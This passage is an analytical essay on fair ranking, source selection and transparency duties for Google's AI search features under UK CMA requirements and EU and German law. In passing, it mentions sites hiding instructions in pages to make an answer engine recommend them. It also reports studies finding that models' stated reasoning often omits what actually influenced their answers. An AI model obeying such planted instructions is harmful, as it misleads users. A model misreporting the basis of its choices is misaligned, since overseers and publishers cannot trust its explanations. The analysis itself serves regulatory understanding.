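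Researchers from the Shaping Competition in the Digital Age group supported including AI features but asked the CMA to clarify the line between fair ranking and self-preferencing. Other respondents wanted the rule to cover Google's access to, and design of, specific features. The CMA replied that it had seen no new evidence or arguments to justify a wider scope. It has kept the fair treatment of specialised search services on its list of possible later measures, so the exclusion may be temporary.

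Google also sought an exemption for new features, arguing that it needs time to learn where a feature belongs on the page and might otherwise launch fewer improvements in the UK. The CMA accepted the argument in part. Paragraph 5 exempts a new feature only for as long as Google strictly needs to test its usefulness, up to six months. Google also wanted the exemption to cover improvements to existing features, and to be able to extend it by notifying the CMA, but the CMA requires prior approval for both. Small tests before launch are exempt from the whole requirement.

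The Professional Publishers Association, quoted in Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent*, said the exemption gives Google "too much room". The criticism has some merit for AI features, because Google revises them often. A booking assistant that favours Google's flights for six months could change travellers' habits before the duty applies to it, and Google could then argue that it ranks the assistant highly because so many people use it. But the exemption suspends only the comparison between Google's services and everyone else's, so Google is still barred from using even a new feature to penalise a comparison site for refusing to advertise or for taking Google to court.

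## Equal treatment among outside sources

A search company can be unfair to a publisher without favouring itself. Suppose two newspapers report the same court case and a Google answer cites only one of them. The other could complain that Google discriminated between two outside sources, but not that it engaged in self-preferencing, because Google owns neither newspaper.

Under EU law, discrimination means treating comparable cases differently without a good reason. If one newspaper had a reporter in court and another ran two lines from a press release, their reports aren't comparable, and citing only the first is an ordinary judgement of relevance. If the reports are equally full, accurate and recent, an AI search engine may still cite only one because its answers are short. Whether that is discrimination depends on how it chose between them.

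A search company has less to gain from favoring some outside sources over others than from promoting its own flight results, but it could reward publishers that license their archives cheaply, or penalize one that sues as a warning to others. It may not need to do either. One publisher told the CMA that it was cautious in commercial negotiations with Google because it could not tell what might affect its search performance. A publisher with that worry may accept worse terms even if nobody on Google's ranking team knows about the negotiation.

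### The four forbidden considerations

Paragraph 4.a of the CMA's notice lists four facts about a publisher that Google "shall not take into account" when it ranks or presents organic results, including those within AI features.

The first is whether the publisher advertises on Google. In the Lisbon example, the airline may buy an advert next to the answer, since the requirement doesn't cover paid placement. But its advertising budget must not affect whether the answer cites its page.

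The second is whether the publisher has any other commercial or contractual arrangement with Google, whichever side pays. This is the broadest of the four. It covers a licence to use a newspaper's archive, and its wording is wide enough to include a cloud-computing contract.

Google must also ignore, when it ranks results, whether a publisher has opted out of its AI search features or of any Google service outside search. A comparison site that blocks the Gemini assistant from using its pages should therefore not lose its place in the search results for doing so.

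The last consideration is whether the publisher has exercised contractual or statutory rights against Google. In its consultation, the CMA gave the example of a publisher that had complained to a regulator about Google. The final wording fits a lawsuit better than such a complaint, and it doesn't obviously fit a newspaper that has only printed hostile articles about the company.

That newspaper would have to rely on the opening words of paragraph 4, which require "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". The next sentence begins "This means Google" and lists specific bans, so Google could argue that the duty consists only of those bans. But the CMA's final decision describes the duty more broadly, as one to ignore irrelevant or unfair considerations, "including" the listed ones. On that reading, acting on a grudge over press coverage breaks the rule, just as acting on a grudge over a lawsuit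 does.

The UK rule is stricter about these facts than Phillips-Brown's distinction between values that override relevance and values that only break ties, because the notice makes no exception for ties. If two fare pages are equally good, Google may choose one because it loads faster, but not because its owner advertises.

This should require little change from Google if it has described its practices accurately. The CMA based the four considerations broadly on Google's own Honest Results Policy, and Google says that commercial relationships do not affect its ranking.

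### What respondents wanted to add

Several businesses thought the list too short or too vague. Lovehoney Group's *CMA Consultation* (2026), a response from a retailer of sex toys, best illustrates why. Specialist retailers told the CMA that Google's SafeSearch system, which filters explicit results, restricted their pages but not those of general retailers such as Amazon and Boots that sold the same or similar products. The specialist retailers reported losing up to 20% of their sales since October 2021.

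Google had no shop of its own to favor in this case, so Lovehoney Group worried that Google would read the requirement as a rule about self-preferencing and conclude that it did not cover SafeSearch. Lovehoney proposed requiring Google to apply the same objective criteria "as between different third-party businesses".

It also wanted a definition of "objective", because Google could otherwise write its own discretionary standards and call them objective. Under its proposed definition, criteria had to be precise enough for outsiders to understand, independently checkable and, where relevant, in line with recognised regulatory standards. Other respondents asked the CMA to say expressly that Google may not consider whether a publisher has licensed its content for AI or chosen to appear in AI features.

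The CMA made none of these changes. It decided that the plain meaning of "objective" was clear enough and that paragraph 4 already covered the other points. The second reason still helps publishers, because Google would find it awkward to argue that it may favour AI licensees, or treat specialist shops worse than general ones, when the regulator has said that paragraph 4 already covers both.

The first answer is less satisfactory. A language model's estimate of how "helpful" a page is could be objective in the sense that the same model scores every page, but not in Lovehoney Group's sense, because no outsider could check the score.

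### The Reddit dispute

The most specific accusation of favouritism among outside sources concerns Reddit, a network of discussion forums that agreed a data partnership with Google in February 2024. A few publishers told the CMA that Google may have made Reddit more prominent after the deal. The CMA noted that Google had changed its ranking in November 2023 to favour content written by users, and updated it again in August 2024. It also cited an analysis by the firm RBH in which Reddit rose from 78th to third most visible website in the United States.

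Google replied that the November 2023 change came several months before the deal, was not specific to Reddit, and was one of a series of improvements meant to show more first-person perspectives.

This is a good answer to the claim that the first update was a reward for the deal, but a weaker one for August 2024, six months after the deal. Companies also negotiate before they sign, so a change a few months earlier doesn't rule out a connection. But Reddit would also have risen steeply without any favouritism if Google had decided that users wanted more forum discussions. Comparing Reddit with similar forums that had no deal would help to separate the two explanations. If they rose about as much, the partnership probably made little difference.

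The CMA saw no direct evidence of unfair ranking decisions, but it had not audited the algorithms, so the question remains open. The lack of evidence is some reason to doubt that there was a crude instruction to boost Reddit, which would probably have left documents behind. It is a much weaker reason to rule out a subtler effect, such as a weight inside a ranking model, which investigators could miss even if they read every policy and interviewed every engineer.

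### A licensed and an unlicensed newspaper

Suppose Google pays one newspaper for its articles and has no agreement with another. Both carry the same story, and the AI answer cites only the licensed paper. Whether this is discrimination depends on why it happened.

If the system adds a bonus to licensed pages, Google has broken the UK rule, because it has taken a commercial arrangement into account. The result should be the same if the contract promises the newspaper a link. The rule excludes "paid-for" content, but the CMA's notes explain that term as sponsored, which describes content whose owner pays Google, not articles that Google pays for.

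The case is harder if the licence gives Google the full text of each article minutes after publication, while the unlicensed newspaper has a paywall and Google's crawler sees only the opening paragraphs. The engine then cites the licensed paper because its text supports more of the answer, not because it signed a contract. This is not discrimination in ranking if the engine would have treated the other paper's full text in the same way.

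But only publishers with a deal can supply the feed, and Google decides who gets one, so the unequal treatment now occurs in the offer of licences rather than in the ranking.

In its response to the CMA, the Football Writers' Association asked for equivalent licensing terms for every qualifying publisher and journalist. It understood that Google was licensing a limited number of major publishers through its News Showcase programme, and feared that smaller titles and individual journalists would lose visitors to AI answers without compensation. The CMA counted this response among those that wanted AI licences kept out of ranking decisions, and said that paragraph 4 covered the point. But paragraph 4 does not grant a right to a licence on equal terms, which goes well beyond ranking.

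A licence could also work against the newspaper that holds it. If Google paid for each use of an article, a system designed to save money would tend to use the free report instead. The newspaper could then argue that Google had penalised it for having a contract.

A German case from before AI answers involved a similar deal. In late 2020 Google agreed with the federal health ministry to show information from the ministry's health portal in prominent boxes when people searched for illnesses. NetDoktor, a commercial health site, went to court, and in February 2021 the Munich regional court provisionally stopped the deal under competition law. Google owned neither site, and the problem was that the deal gave one outside publisher a position that others could not earn by being more relevant.

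### Opting out of the answer

In the next case, a newspaper tells Google not to use its articles in AI answers. The newspaper keeps its place in the list of links but disappears from the AI Overview above the list.

The UK's Publisher Conduct Requirement gives publishers that choice. According to the CMA's notice, Google must offer them effective controls over the use of content it crawls for search, both for training its models and for grounding their answers. The controls must cover the Gemini assistant as well as AI Overviews and AI Mode, so the requirement applies more widely than the Fair Ranking requirement. It took effect on 3 December 2026, but Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold single pages from grounding in search.

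Google does not discriminate against the newspaper by leaving it out of the answer, because the newspaper asked to be left out. Read literally, though, the Fair Ranking requirement seems to forbid this, because Google may not consider an opt-out in any ranking decision, including ranking within AI features. The CMA sees no conflict between the two requirements. The sensible reading is that an opted-out page never becomes a candidate for the answer, so Google makes no ranking decision about it.

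Some doubt remains about links that Google adds beside an answer as further reading, because the controls cover training and grounding, and a link alone might involve neither. If Google gave such links to everyone except publishers that had opted out, those publishers could argue that Google was taking their choice into account. Google could reply that its model has to read a page before recommending it.

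The anti-retaliation rule protects the newspaper's place in the list. Under paragraph 9 of the notice, Google may not penalise publishers for using the controls, for example by ranking them lower in the rest of search. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* apply this to presentation too. Google should not redesign a publisher's entry to reduce clicks, and the publisher should not lose its snippet, the short extract below a link.

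The rule depends on Google's purpose, and the notes accept that Google may not be able to control every "second order" effect of the controls on ranking. Google described one such effect during the consultation. It said that it fine-tunes some models (trains them further on particular material) and uses them for ranking as well as for writing answers. Keeping a publisher's pages out of fine-tuning could therefore make Google worse at judging their relevance. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) concludes that Google can mitigate this risk. If Google doesn't, a newspaper that opted out could rank lower without anyone intending it, and would have difficulty proving a breach.

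The CMA added paragraph 9 because publishers might fear that Google would punish a British opt-out by downranking them in another country. The duties on controls and attribution apply only to what people in the UK see, but the notice puts no such limit on paragraph 9. The Fair Ranking requirement covers only results shown in the UK. A British newspaper with many American readers therefore seems to be protected from being downranked abroad for opting out, but not for suing Google.

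The notes still allow Google to promote the benefits of AI features to publishers and to negotiate agreements with them about the use of the controls. So Google can pay a newspaper not to opt out, but the Fair Ranking requirement prevents it from offering a better position in return.

Many publishers may feel they have no real choice. Some told the CMA that AI Overviews are too prominent for them to opt out in practice. A newspaper that opts out still loses visitors when an overview appears above its link, and it also loses the clicks it would have received as a cited source. If all newspapers opted out together, Google's answers about the news would get worse and Google would have a reason to negotiate. When only one opts out, the main effect is that Google cites a competitor instead.

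Publishers also wanted finer controls. *The Tiger Awakes*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the Professional Publishers Association welcomed the requirement but criticised the lack of separate choices for each feature and purpose. A newspaper, for example, can't appear in AI Overviews but stay out of AI Mode. The CMA thought separate controls might be more onerous and too complicated for publishers to use well.

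The notice also bars Google from getting around an opt-out by acquiring the same content elsewhere, for example by paying another company to crawl the site. But the CMA lets Google use open-source datasets containing legally obtained copies of that content, although many publishers objected. The CMA reasons that anyone can use such datasets, so Google gains nothing from its position in search.

### The European Commission's investigation

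In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google abuses its dominant position by using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and without letting them refuse unless they give up their place in Google Search. It is also examining whether Google gives itself access to publishers' and YouTube creators' content on terms that rival AI developers can't get.

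Most of this is not about discrimination among publishers. If Google uses every newspaper's articles without paying, it treats them all alike, but equal treatment is no defence to a charge of imposing unfair terms. A working opt-out would address the complaint that publishers cannot refuse, but would leave the question of payment open. The CMA has said it will take account of developments in the Commission's case and bring forward further measures if publishers need them to get a fair exchange of value.

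Selective licensing fits a different part of EU competition law. One example of abuse in Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is applying different conditions to equivalent transactions and so putting some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage. An unlicensed newspaper could argue that Google pays a rival paper for the same kind of article that it takes from the newspaper for free. The newspaper would have to show that the transactions were equivalent and that the difference harmed its ability to compete. A local paper may not be offering Google the same thing as a national daily with a large archive.

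### The same criteria, but large brands win

In the last case, Google applies the same criteria to every source, but large brands do better. Suppose the engine prefers fare pages from companies that many other websites mention. It would then favor a famous airline over a small travel agency that offers the same fare on an equally clear page.

This could be indirect discrimination, where a neutral test puts one group at a particular disadvantage, but it is not direct discrimination, because nobody asked whether the agency was small. A minimum height for police officers, for example, is indirect discrimination because it excludes more women than men. Such a test is usually lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and no milder test would work as well. The aim here is legitimate, since booking with an unknown company carries a greater risk of fraud. But the engine could perhaps check whether the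 agency belongs to a travel-protection scheme, which would address the risk without excluding honest small firms.

The preference might also come from the language model's greater familiarity with famous names rather than from a criterion Google chose. It would then be hard to say that Google "took into account" the size of the business at all. Experiments that change only the name on a page can test whether this familiarity affects citations.

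The UK rule deals poorly with this case. Size isn't one of the four forbidden considerations, and the preference doesn't benefit a Google service. The general duty to apply non-discriminatory criteria might cover indirect effects, and the CMA's reply to Lovehoney Group gives that reading some support. But the CMA's notes mention relevance, quality and user context as proper criteria, and Google could present a preference for established names as a judgement of quality.

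Google must also accept publishers' feedback about material changes that harm the functioning of a UK market, and must report to the CMA if at least 50 different publishers complain within 30 business days. The process isn't meant for complaints solely about one publisher falling behind another, so the travel agency would need to show a wider effect and find others in the same position. The CMA may then discuss the change with Google, though it doesn't intend to second-guess the policy's objective.

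This works better for written policies than for models. A change counts as material only if publishers can act on it or Google can explain what is changing and why. If Google replaced its language model and small agencies disappeared from its answers for reasons Google couldn't explain, the feedback process might not apply. The CMA can raise older policies on its own initiative, but only those that would have counted as material changes.

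Google's spam policy is a current EU example of a general policy with unequal effects. It names no publisher, but it hit those hosting other firms' content, such as coupon pages. The European Commission opened a case into the policy under the Digital Markets Act in November 2025. One affected publisher told the CMA that Google had rejected six reconsideration requests and given feedback on only one of them, although a seventh succeeded for one of the two penalised sections of its site.

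### Germany's rule for journalism

German law comes closer to covering all three cases, but only for journalism. The Media State Treaty, an agreement among the 16 federal states that has applied since November 2020, regulates "media intermediaries", which include search engines and social networks. Section 93 requires them to publish their main criteria for selecting and presenting content. Section 94 bars them from discriminating against journalistic content if they have a particularly strong influence on its visibility.

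Under the treaty, an intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria, for or against a particular provider, without an objective reason. It also discriminates if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder some providers, directly or indirectly.

The first definition covers the licensed newspaper if Google's published criteria don't mention licences and its answers regularly favour licensees. If Google published a preference for its partners, favouring them would follow its criteria, and the unlicensed paper would have to rely on the second definition. If a newspaper has opted out, that is an objective reason for its absence. The second definition fits the case of the large brands well, provided they are news titles. A local paper could argue that a test based on mentions elsewhere on the web indirectly excludes it.

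The rule covers only sources that are treated unequally "systematically", so one missing citation would not prove a violation. Generated answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a newspaper would need evidence from many queries. Generally, only the provider of the journalistic content can complain, although the state media authorities, which enforce the treaty, may act on their own in obvious cases. The comparison site, the airline and probably the forum in the Lisbon answer would have no claim.

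It is also unclear whether the treaty covers generated answers. Under its definition, a media intermediary gathers, selects and presents other people's journalism without combining it into a single overall offering. Google could argue that an AI answer does combine journalism in this way, since it merges several reports into one text. A newspaper could reply that the answer still links to each source separately, and that Google Search as a whole remains an intermediary regardless of what one feature does.

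## Duties to explain how sources are chosen

A publisher that suspects discrimination rarely knows enough to prove it. A newspaper without a licence can see that an answer cites its licensed rival, but not whether the reason was the licence, a paywall or a better article. Ranking laws therefore also require companies to explain how they rank. This is the least controversial kind of duty, and even Grimmelmann thought it sensible to make search engines disclose commercial relationships that affect rankings. But a duty to explain depends on the company knowing why one page ranked above another, and it may not know when a language model chooses the sources.

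### What EU law requires

The most detailed duty is in Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation. A search engine must publish the "main parameters" that, individually or together, are most significant in determining ranking, and their relative importance. It must write this description in plain language and keep it up to date. The description should tell the owner of a website whether, and how far, the engine considers the site's design and the characteristics of what the site sells. If anyone can pay to influence the ranking, directly or indirectly, the engine must describe that too.

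One of the recitals defines "main parameter" broadly to include general criteria, processes, specific signals inside an algorithm and mechanisms for demoting pages. It also cites predictability for businesses as a reason to describe the parameters in advance. The search engine does not have to reveal its algorithms, or any information that would with reasonable certainty let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results.

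The Digital Markets Act is much vaguer. Article 6(5) requires gatekeepers to apply "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" to ranking, but the Act doesn't define "transparent". A recital refers instead to the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 of the older regulation. If the EU repeals that regulation, the gatekeepers' duty will remain without the main guide to its meaning.

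Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, but not search engines, to explain their recommender systems. Article 38 requires very large search engines to offer an option without profiling, "in addition to" the requirements in Article 27. A publisher could argue from this wording that the drafters thought Article 27 already applied to search engines, but a passing reference is a weak basis for a new duty. Offering an option without profiling also doesn't show publishers how the engine picks sources.

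The Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act does not oblige OpenAI to publish its criteria for citing pages. The Platform-to-Business Regulation probably does, although enforcement is up to the member states.

### Paragraph 6 of the UK requirement

The UK's Fair Ranking requirement contains two transparency duties, both in paragraph 6. The permanent duty requires Google to publish "sufficient information" about how it ranks and presents organic results, including within AI features, and how it places them relative to those features. Under the CMA's interpretative notes, publishers should be able to understand how Google makes ranking decisions and identify possible discrimination. The CMA expects Google to cover at least its ranking criteria, policies and procedures.

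The other duty is to give notice of "material changes" before they start to roll out in the UK. Google must give at least 30 business days' notice, about six weeks, of a change whose effect publishers can avoid or reduce. The minimum is 15 business days for other changes that may shift rankings significantly, if Google can explain them.

The CMA's final decision gives examples of both. Google's policy on content that one firm places on another's site, which hurt the coupon company, would have needed 30 days, because a site can remove the content. Google's 2019 introduction of BERT, a language model meant to interpret queries better, would have needed 15 days.

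A notice about a policy should describe the change, its purpose and, where possible, the types of publisher it may affect. For a ranking criterion, Google has to state the objective but not the "proxy signals" it uses to measure that objective. For example, it might announce that it will favour pages with current fares without revealing that it judges this by how often a page's prices change.

The CMA first proposed 30 business days' notice for every material change, and some publishers wanted three to six months for major ones. Google replied that delays would leave users exposed to spam and malware, and that publishers gain little from early warning of a change they cannot respond to. The CMA accepted the second point when it settled on 15 days. This slightly undervalues notice, because a travel site that can't avoid a change can still delay hiring, warn its advertisers and record how often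 answers cite it for later comparison.

The larger weakness is that the duty to give notice applies only if Google can explain the change. Like the feedback process, it may therefore not apply when a new model stops citing small agencies for reasons Google doesn't understand. BERT shows that adopting a new language model can count as a material change, but BERT had a fairly clear purpose. A general upgrade that makes answers "more helpful" is harder to explain, and Google might class it as one of the everyday improvements that need no notice. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR compliance reporting notice* does at least require Google to tell the CMA about changes it decided were not material, and roughly why.

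### What Google may withhold

The interpretative notes let Google leave three kinds of information out of its notices of change:

- minor everyday ranking improvements
- information that could lead to manipulation of search results or undermine the aim of the change
- commercial information whose disclosure might significantly harm Google's legitimate business interests

Google must tell the CMA what it has left out on commercial grounds, and why. The notes don't clearly require the same when Google leaves something out to prevent manipulation, which is probably the reason it will give most often. The threshold for withholding information is also lower in the UK than in the EU. A search engine relying on the EU exception needs "reasonable certainty" that disclosure would enable manipulation that deceives or harms consumers. In the UK it is enough that disclosure "could" lead to manipulation,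 which is true of almost any useful fact about ranking.

Two features of the UK rules limit the harm the exceptions can do. They apply to notices of change, not to the permanent duty to explain how ranking works. They also appear only in the notes, so the CMA can narrow them without changing the requirement itself. Google had wanted them in the requirement.

### What Google has published

Google argued that it already explains a great deal. In an annex to its consultation response, Google (2026) listed its guides, blogs and videos for site owners and the guidelines for its quality raters, the outside workers who judge samples of search results. Under the guidelines, which run to more than 180 pages, raters look for trustworthy pages, partly by considering the author's experience and expertise. Google says it designs its algorithms to return such pages. Almost all of this material concerns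 the ranked list.

Google also offered the CMA its Fair Wholepage Composition Policy and the account of how AI answers present results fairly. It seems to have published at least part of the account. Montti (2026) reported on 30 November 2026, in *Google's New Documentation Shows How AI Search Ranks Web Pages*, that Google had explained how its AI search selects pages and how site owners can improve their chances of being cited. Petrarca (2026), in *Google's New Documentation Reveals How AI Search Selects and Ranks Web Pages*, describes a four-stage process, starting with retrieval, in which a customised version of Gemini works alongside Google's usual ranking and quality systems.

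Google may have had a different duty in mind. Since 3 December, the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* has required it to explain how it attributes content and how it measures the factuality of its AI features. For an explanation of how Google selects links, its guide for site owners refers readers to a page on "attribution and factuality", which is nearly the wording of that duty. An explanation of accuracy is useful to publishers, but it doesn't show that Google treats them equally.

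Google's compliance reports to the CMA must link to public versions of its Fair Wholepage Composition Policy and its Honest Results Policy, and the first report is due on 17 January 2027. The Honest Results Policy is already public, but it is unclear whether Google had published the Fair Wholepage Composition Policy by early December.

### What a "main parameter" is when a model chooses

The meaning of "main parameter" is fairly clear for a ranked list, because the engine scores pages on signals such as relevance and freshness and gives some signals more weight than others. In machine learning, however, a parameter is one of the billions of numbers inside a model, and publishing all of them would not help a travel agency understand how sources are chosen.

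Another approach is to look at the provider's instructions to the model. If the model is told to prefer recent and reliable pages, recency and reliability are general criteria, which the EU recital covers. But the model may also prefer famous names without being told to. Article 5 covers the parameters most significant in "determining" ranking, and this wording is about effects, not intentions. If the provider has measured a strong preference for famous names, it should have to disclose it.

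A provider can't state the relative importance of anything without some measurement, even if it objects that the law requires it to describe its system, not to do research on it. Google tests its search engine constantly, so it is well able to measure. It could not honestly say that reputation counts for 30% of a citation, because the model has no such weight. But if its tests showed that pages with the full price in the text got more citations than otherwise identical pages without it, reporting that result would be a good description of a main parameter, even though no engineer set it.

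### Explaining retrieval, selection and a single answer

How much a provider can explain depends on the step. Retrieval is the easiest to explain because it still works much like ordinary search. Budaraju writes of improving how Google will "show and rank links" in its AI features, so the company evidently thinks there is a ranking to explain. A full explanation would also cover how many pages reach the model, whether there is a limit for each site, and whether any pages or data arrive by a route closed to others. The company can answer these questions because they concern its own design decisions.

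The provider can describe the instructions it gives the model for selecting sources and the tendencies it finds in tests. From this, the comparison site could learn what usually helps a source get selected, but not why one particular answer left the site out.

A provider's records can only partly explain why an answer left out a particular page. In the Lisbon example, a provider that keeps logs can tell the owners of 40 pages that the model never saw their pages, and perhaps which rule excluded them. The owners of the other six pages can learn only that the model saw their pages but did not cite them. No EU or UK ranking duty gives any of these owners a right to this information. The UK requirement comes closest, because Google must give a substantive reply to a publisher that asks it to reconsider a manual action. But a manual action is a penalty that a member of staff imposes, which does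 not include a language model leaving out a page.

### Whether a model can explain its own choices

Asking the model why it left out a source does not fill the gap, because its answer is more generated text, not a record of what happened. For example, it will readily generate the explanation that it left out a comparison site because the prices looked old, whether or not that was the reason.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025) tested how well models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Similarly,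 a well-known brand on a web page could affect a model's choice of sources without appearing in its explanation.

Research on the internal workings of models points to the same conclusion. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

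*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a page that supports a sentence from a page the model relied on to write it. A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a page that happens to support it. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model had not relied on the cited page. An explanation such as "we cite the pages that informed the answer" could therefore be wrong about half the time, even if every cited page supported the text.

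METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more encouraging evidence in 2025. When a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. But preferring a familiar airline to an obscure agency takes no elaborate reasoning, so the less encouraging results are probably the better guide here. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly did not involve web search, so today's answer engines may do better or worse.

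A regulator should not accept a model's stated reason for choosing or leaving out a source unless the provider has checked it. The provider can do this by changing the supposed reason and running the query again several times. For example, if a model says it left out a site because its prices were old, and the site still gets no citation after the provider updates the prices, the old prices were probably not the reason.

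### The objection that disclosure invites manipulation

Google's main argument against detailed disclosure is that websites would exploit it. Its example is PageRank, which treats links from other sites as a sign of quality. Once site owners knew this, some bought links, so Google now uses secret signals to detect the practice. Google also argues that competitors would copy its methods, and that its systems are too complex and change too often for a detailed description to be practical.

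The argument that disclosure helps sites manipulate rankings is right about proxies like links, which are easy to fake, but much weaker for the qualities those proxies are meant to measure. If Google announces that it prefers pages with accurate and complete fares, the easiest way for a comparison site to exploit this is to publish accurate and complete fares. The CMA's distinction between objectives and proxy signals therefore seems about right.

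Some disclosures carry hardly any risk. If Google confirms that it ignores advertising budgets and lawsuits, spammers gain nothing, because they cannot manipulate rankings through factors that have no effect. Secrecy has not stopped manipulation either, since a large industry of consultants already works out by trial and error what search engines reward.

The objection is stronger for generated answers in one respect, because a model reads the pages it retrieves and a site can include instructions to the model, perhaps in hidden text, to recommend the site. Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate generated responses, and publishing Google's exact instructions to the model would make such attacks easier. That is a reason to keep the wording of those instructions secret, but not the criteria for choosing sources.

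### Paid placement

Payment is the one ranking factor that almost nobody argues search engines should hide. EU consumer law bans undisclosed adverts and undisclosed payments for a higher position, and the ban applies to search engines. The Digital Services Act's advertising rules follow the same pattern as its recommender rules. Article 26, on labelling adverts, binds only online platforms, while Article 39 requires very large search engines to keep a public archive of the adverts they show.

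Google began showing adverts in some AI Overviews in the United States in 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of labelled adverts below ChatGPT's answers and promised that they would not influence the answers. An advert in a separate box is easy to label, but one written into the answer itself would be much harder. If an airline paid for the words "usually the cheapest", a "sponsored" label at the end of the paragraph would not show the reader which sentence the airline had bought.

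Payment can also be less direct than an advert. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT, and charged merchants a fee on each sale. The company said in *Buy it in ChatGPT* that product results were unsponsored and that it did not prefer items with the feature. But it added that when several merchants sold the same product, it ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. This was a candid disclosure of a parameter that merchants could understand and act on. Because merchants paid for a sale, not specifically for a higher place, the consumer ban on undisclosed payments might not have covered the fee. Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation fits better because it includes indirect payment.

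Under the notes, the UK requirement's exclusion of paid content also covers where Google puts adverts and how much of the page they fill. The comparison site could not use the requirement to complain about an unlabelled advert inside the Lisbon answer, or about one that pushed the site's link off the screen. It would have to rely on general consumer law and on Google's *Our Honest Results Policy*, in which the company says it always labels adverts clearly. The CMA still lists greater transparency in search advertising as a possible later measure.

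The exclusion makes the label more important than it looks. If one paragraph contains both an airline's advert and a citation of its page, only the label shows which of the two the airline may lawfully pay to influence, and Google decides what to label.

### A test for explanations

None of these laws defines precisely when an explanation is adequate. A workable standard would be whether a publisher could use the explanation to predict how a change would affect citation. This fits the EU's stated aim of predictability and the UK's aim of letting publishers identify discrimination, and a regulator could check whether an explanation meets it. Here is how well Google's published material would meet this standard for five changes that the comparison site in the Lisbon example might consider.

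| Change | What the site could predict | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Google from showing snippets of its pages | It will lose its citations, because AI features use only pages that can appear with a snippet | Yes |
| Stop advertising on Google | No effect | Yes, if the policy is accurate |
| Buy links from other websites | A possible penalty for spam | Yes |
| Add baggage fees to every fare | Raters would probably prefer the page; the effect on citation is unclear | Barely |
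| Become better known | Raters consider reputation; the model's own preference for known names is unclear | No |

Google explains eligibility and prohibited conduct well, but it explains poorly what makes a model choose one good page over another, which is what honest publishers most want to know. The late November documentation may improve Google's results in the last two rows of the table.

Because generated answers vary, the site can predict only how often it will be cited across many answers, not whether a given answer will cite it. Competitors also change their pages. To allow for both, the site could add baggage fees to half of its route pages and compare the two halves a month later. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)* gives site owners data on individual pages that would help, though it shows at most 1,000 rows. A false explanation would also fail the test, because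 its predictions would turn out wrong.

Spammers can use a prediction as well as honest publishers can. Requiring Google to predict only the direction of an effect would help, and so would letting it withhold predictions about changes that don't benefit readers. The comparison site needs to know that complete fares help, but not how many times to repeat the word "Lisbon".

A publisher also can't change some of the facts that affect whether it gets cited, such as its size or age. The standard should cover these as well, because they can help publishers find possible evidence of indirect discrimination. For example, a small agency might be able to predict that an identical page from a large company would get more citations. If the provider doesn't know whether size matters, it should have to test this or admit that it doesn't know.

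An adequate explanation can still describe unlawful conduct. If Google told newspapers that signing a licence would get them cited more often, the newspapers could predict the effect of signing and would have the evidence they needed for a complaint under paragraph 4.

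## Citation share as a measure of fair treatment

A publisher that gets no useful explanation from a search company can still put a few hundred questions to its answer engine and count how often each website is cited. Companies already sell such counts to marketers. The method needs no help from the provider, so it is the easiest way to check compliance. But a count is evidence of unfairness only if the auditor has a sound baseline to compare it with.

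### The formula and its variants

Citation share is the number of citations that one source gets in a set of answers, divided by the number that all sources get. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, writes it as

s(d) = c(d) / C

where c(d) is the number of citations to website d and C is the total. The Lisbon answer cites four pages once each, so each has a share of 25%.

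Sielinski distinguishes citation share from prevalence, the fraction of answers that cite a website at least once. If one newspaper gets ten citations in a single answer and another gets one citation in each of ten answers, their citation shares are equal, but the second can reach ten times as many readers. Raw citation counts are worse than either measure for comparing engines, because engines differ so much in how many links they add. In Sielinski's data, Gemini typically gave 36 to 40 citations per answer and OpenAI's SearchGPT gave 5 to 7. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 queries on politics, health and the environment to four engines and counted distinct sources. It found the opposite order, with 14.7 per answer for ChatGPT and 7.3 for Gemini.

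Citation share also ignores how much of an answer rests on each source. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, proposed two measures that take this into account:

- word share = words in the sentences that cite the source ÷ words in the whole answer
- position-adjusted share = the same sum, with each sentence's words multiplied by e^(−p/n), ÷ words in the whole answer

Here p is the sentence's position in the answer and n is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites several sources, each is credited with an equal share of its words.

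Suppose the Lisbon answer has 100 words in four sentences. The first 40 words cite the airline, the next 30 cite the comparison site, the next 20 cite both the newspaper and the forum thread, and the last 10 cite no source.

| Source | Citation share | Word share | Position-adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 25% | 40% | 31% |
| Comparison site | 25% | 30% | 18% |
| Newspaper | 25% | 10% | 5% |
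| Forum thread | 25% | 10% | 5% |

The four sources look equal if the auditor counts links. By word count, the airline gets four times as much of the answer as the newspaper, and more than six times as much after the adjustment for position. The last column adds up to well under 100% because the formula discounts even the opening sentence, so only the ratios between sources are meaningful.

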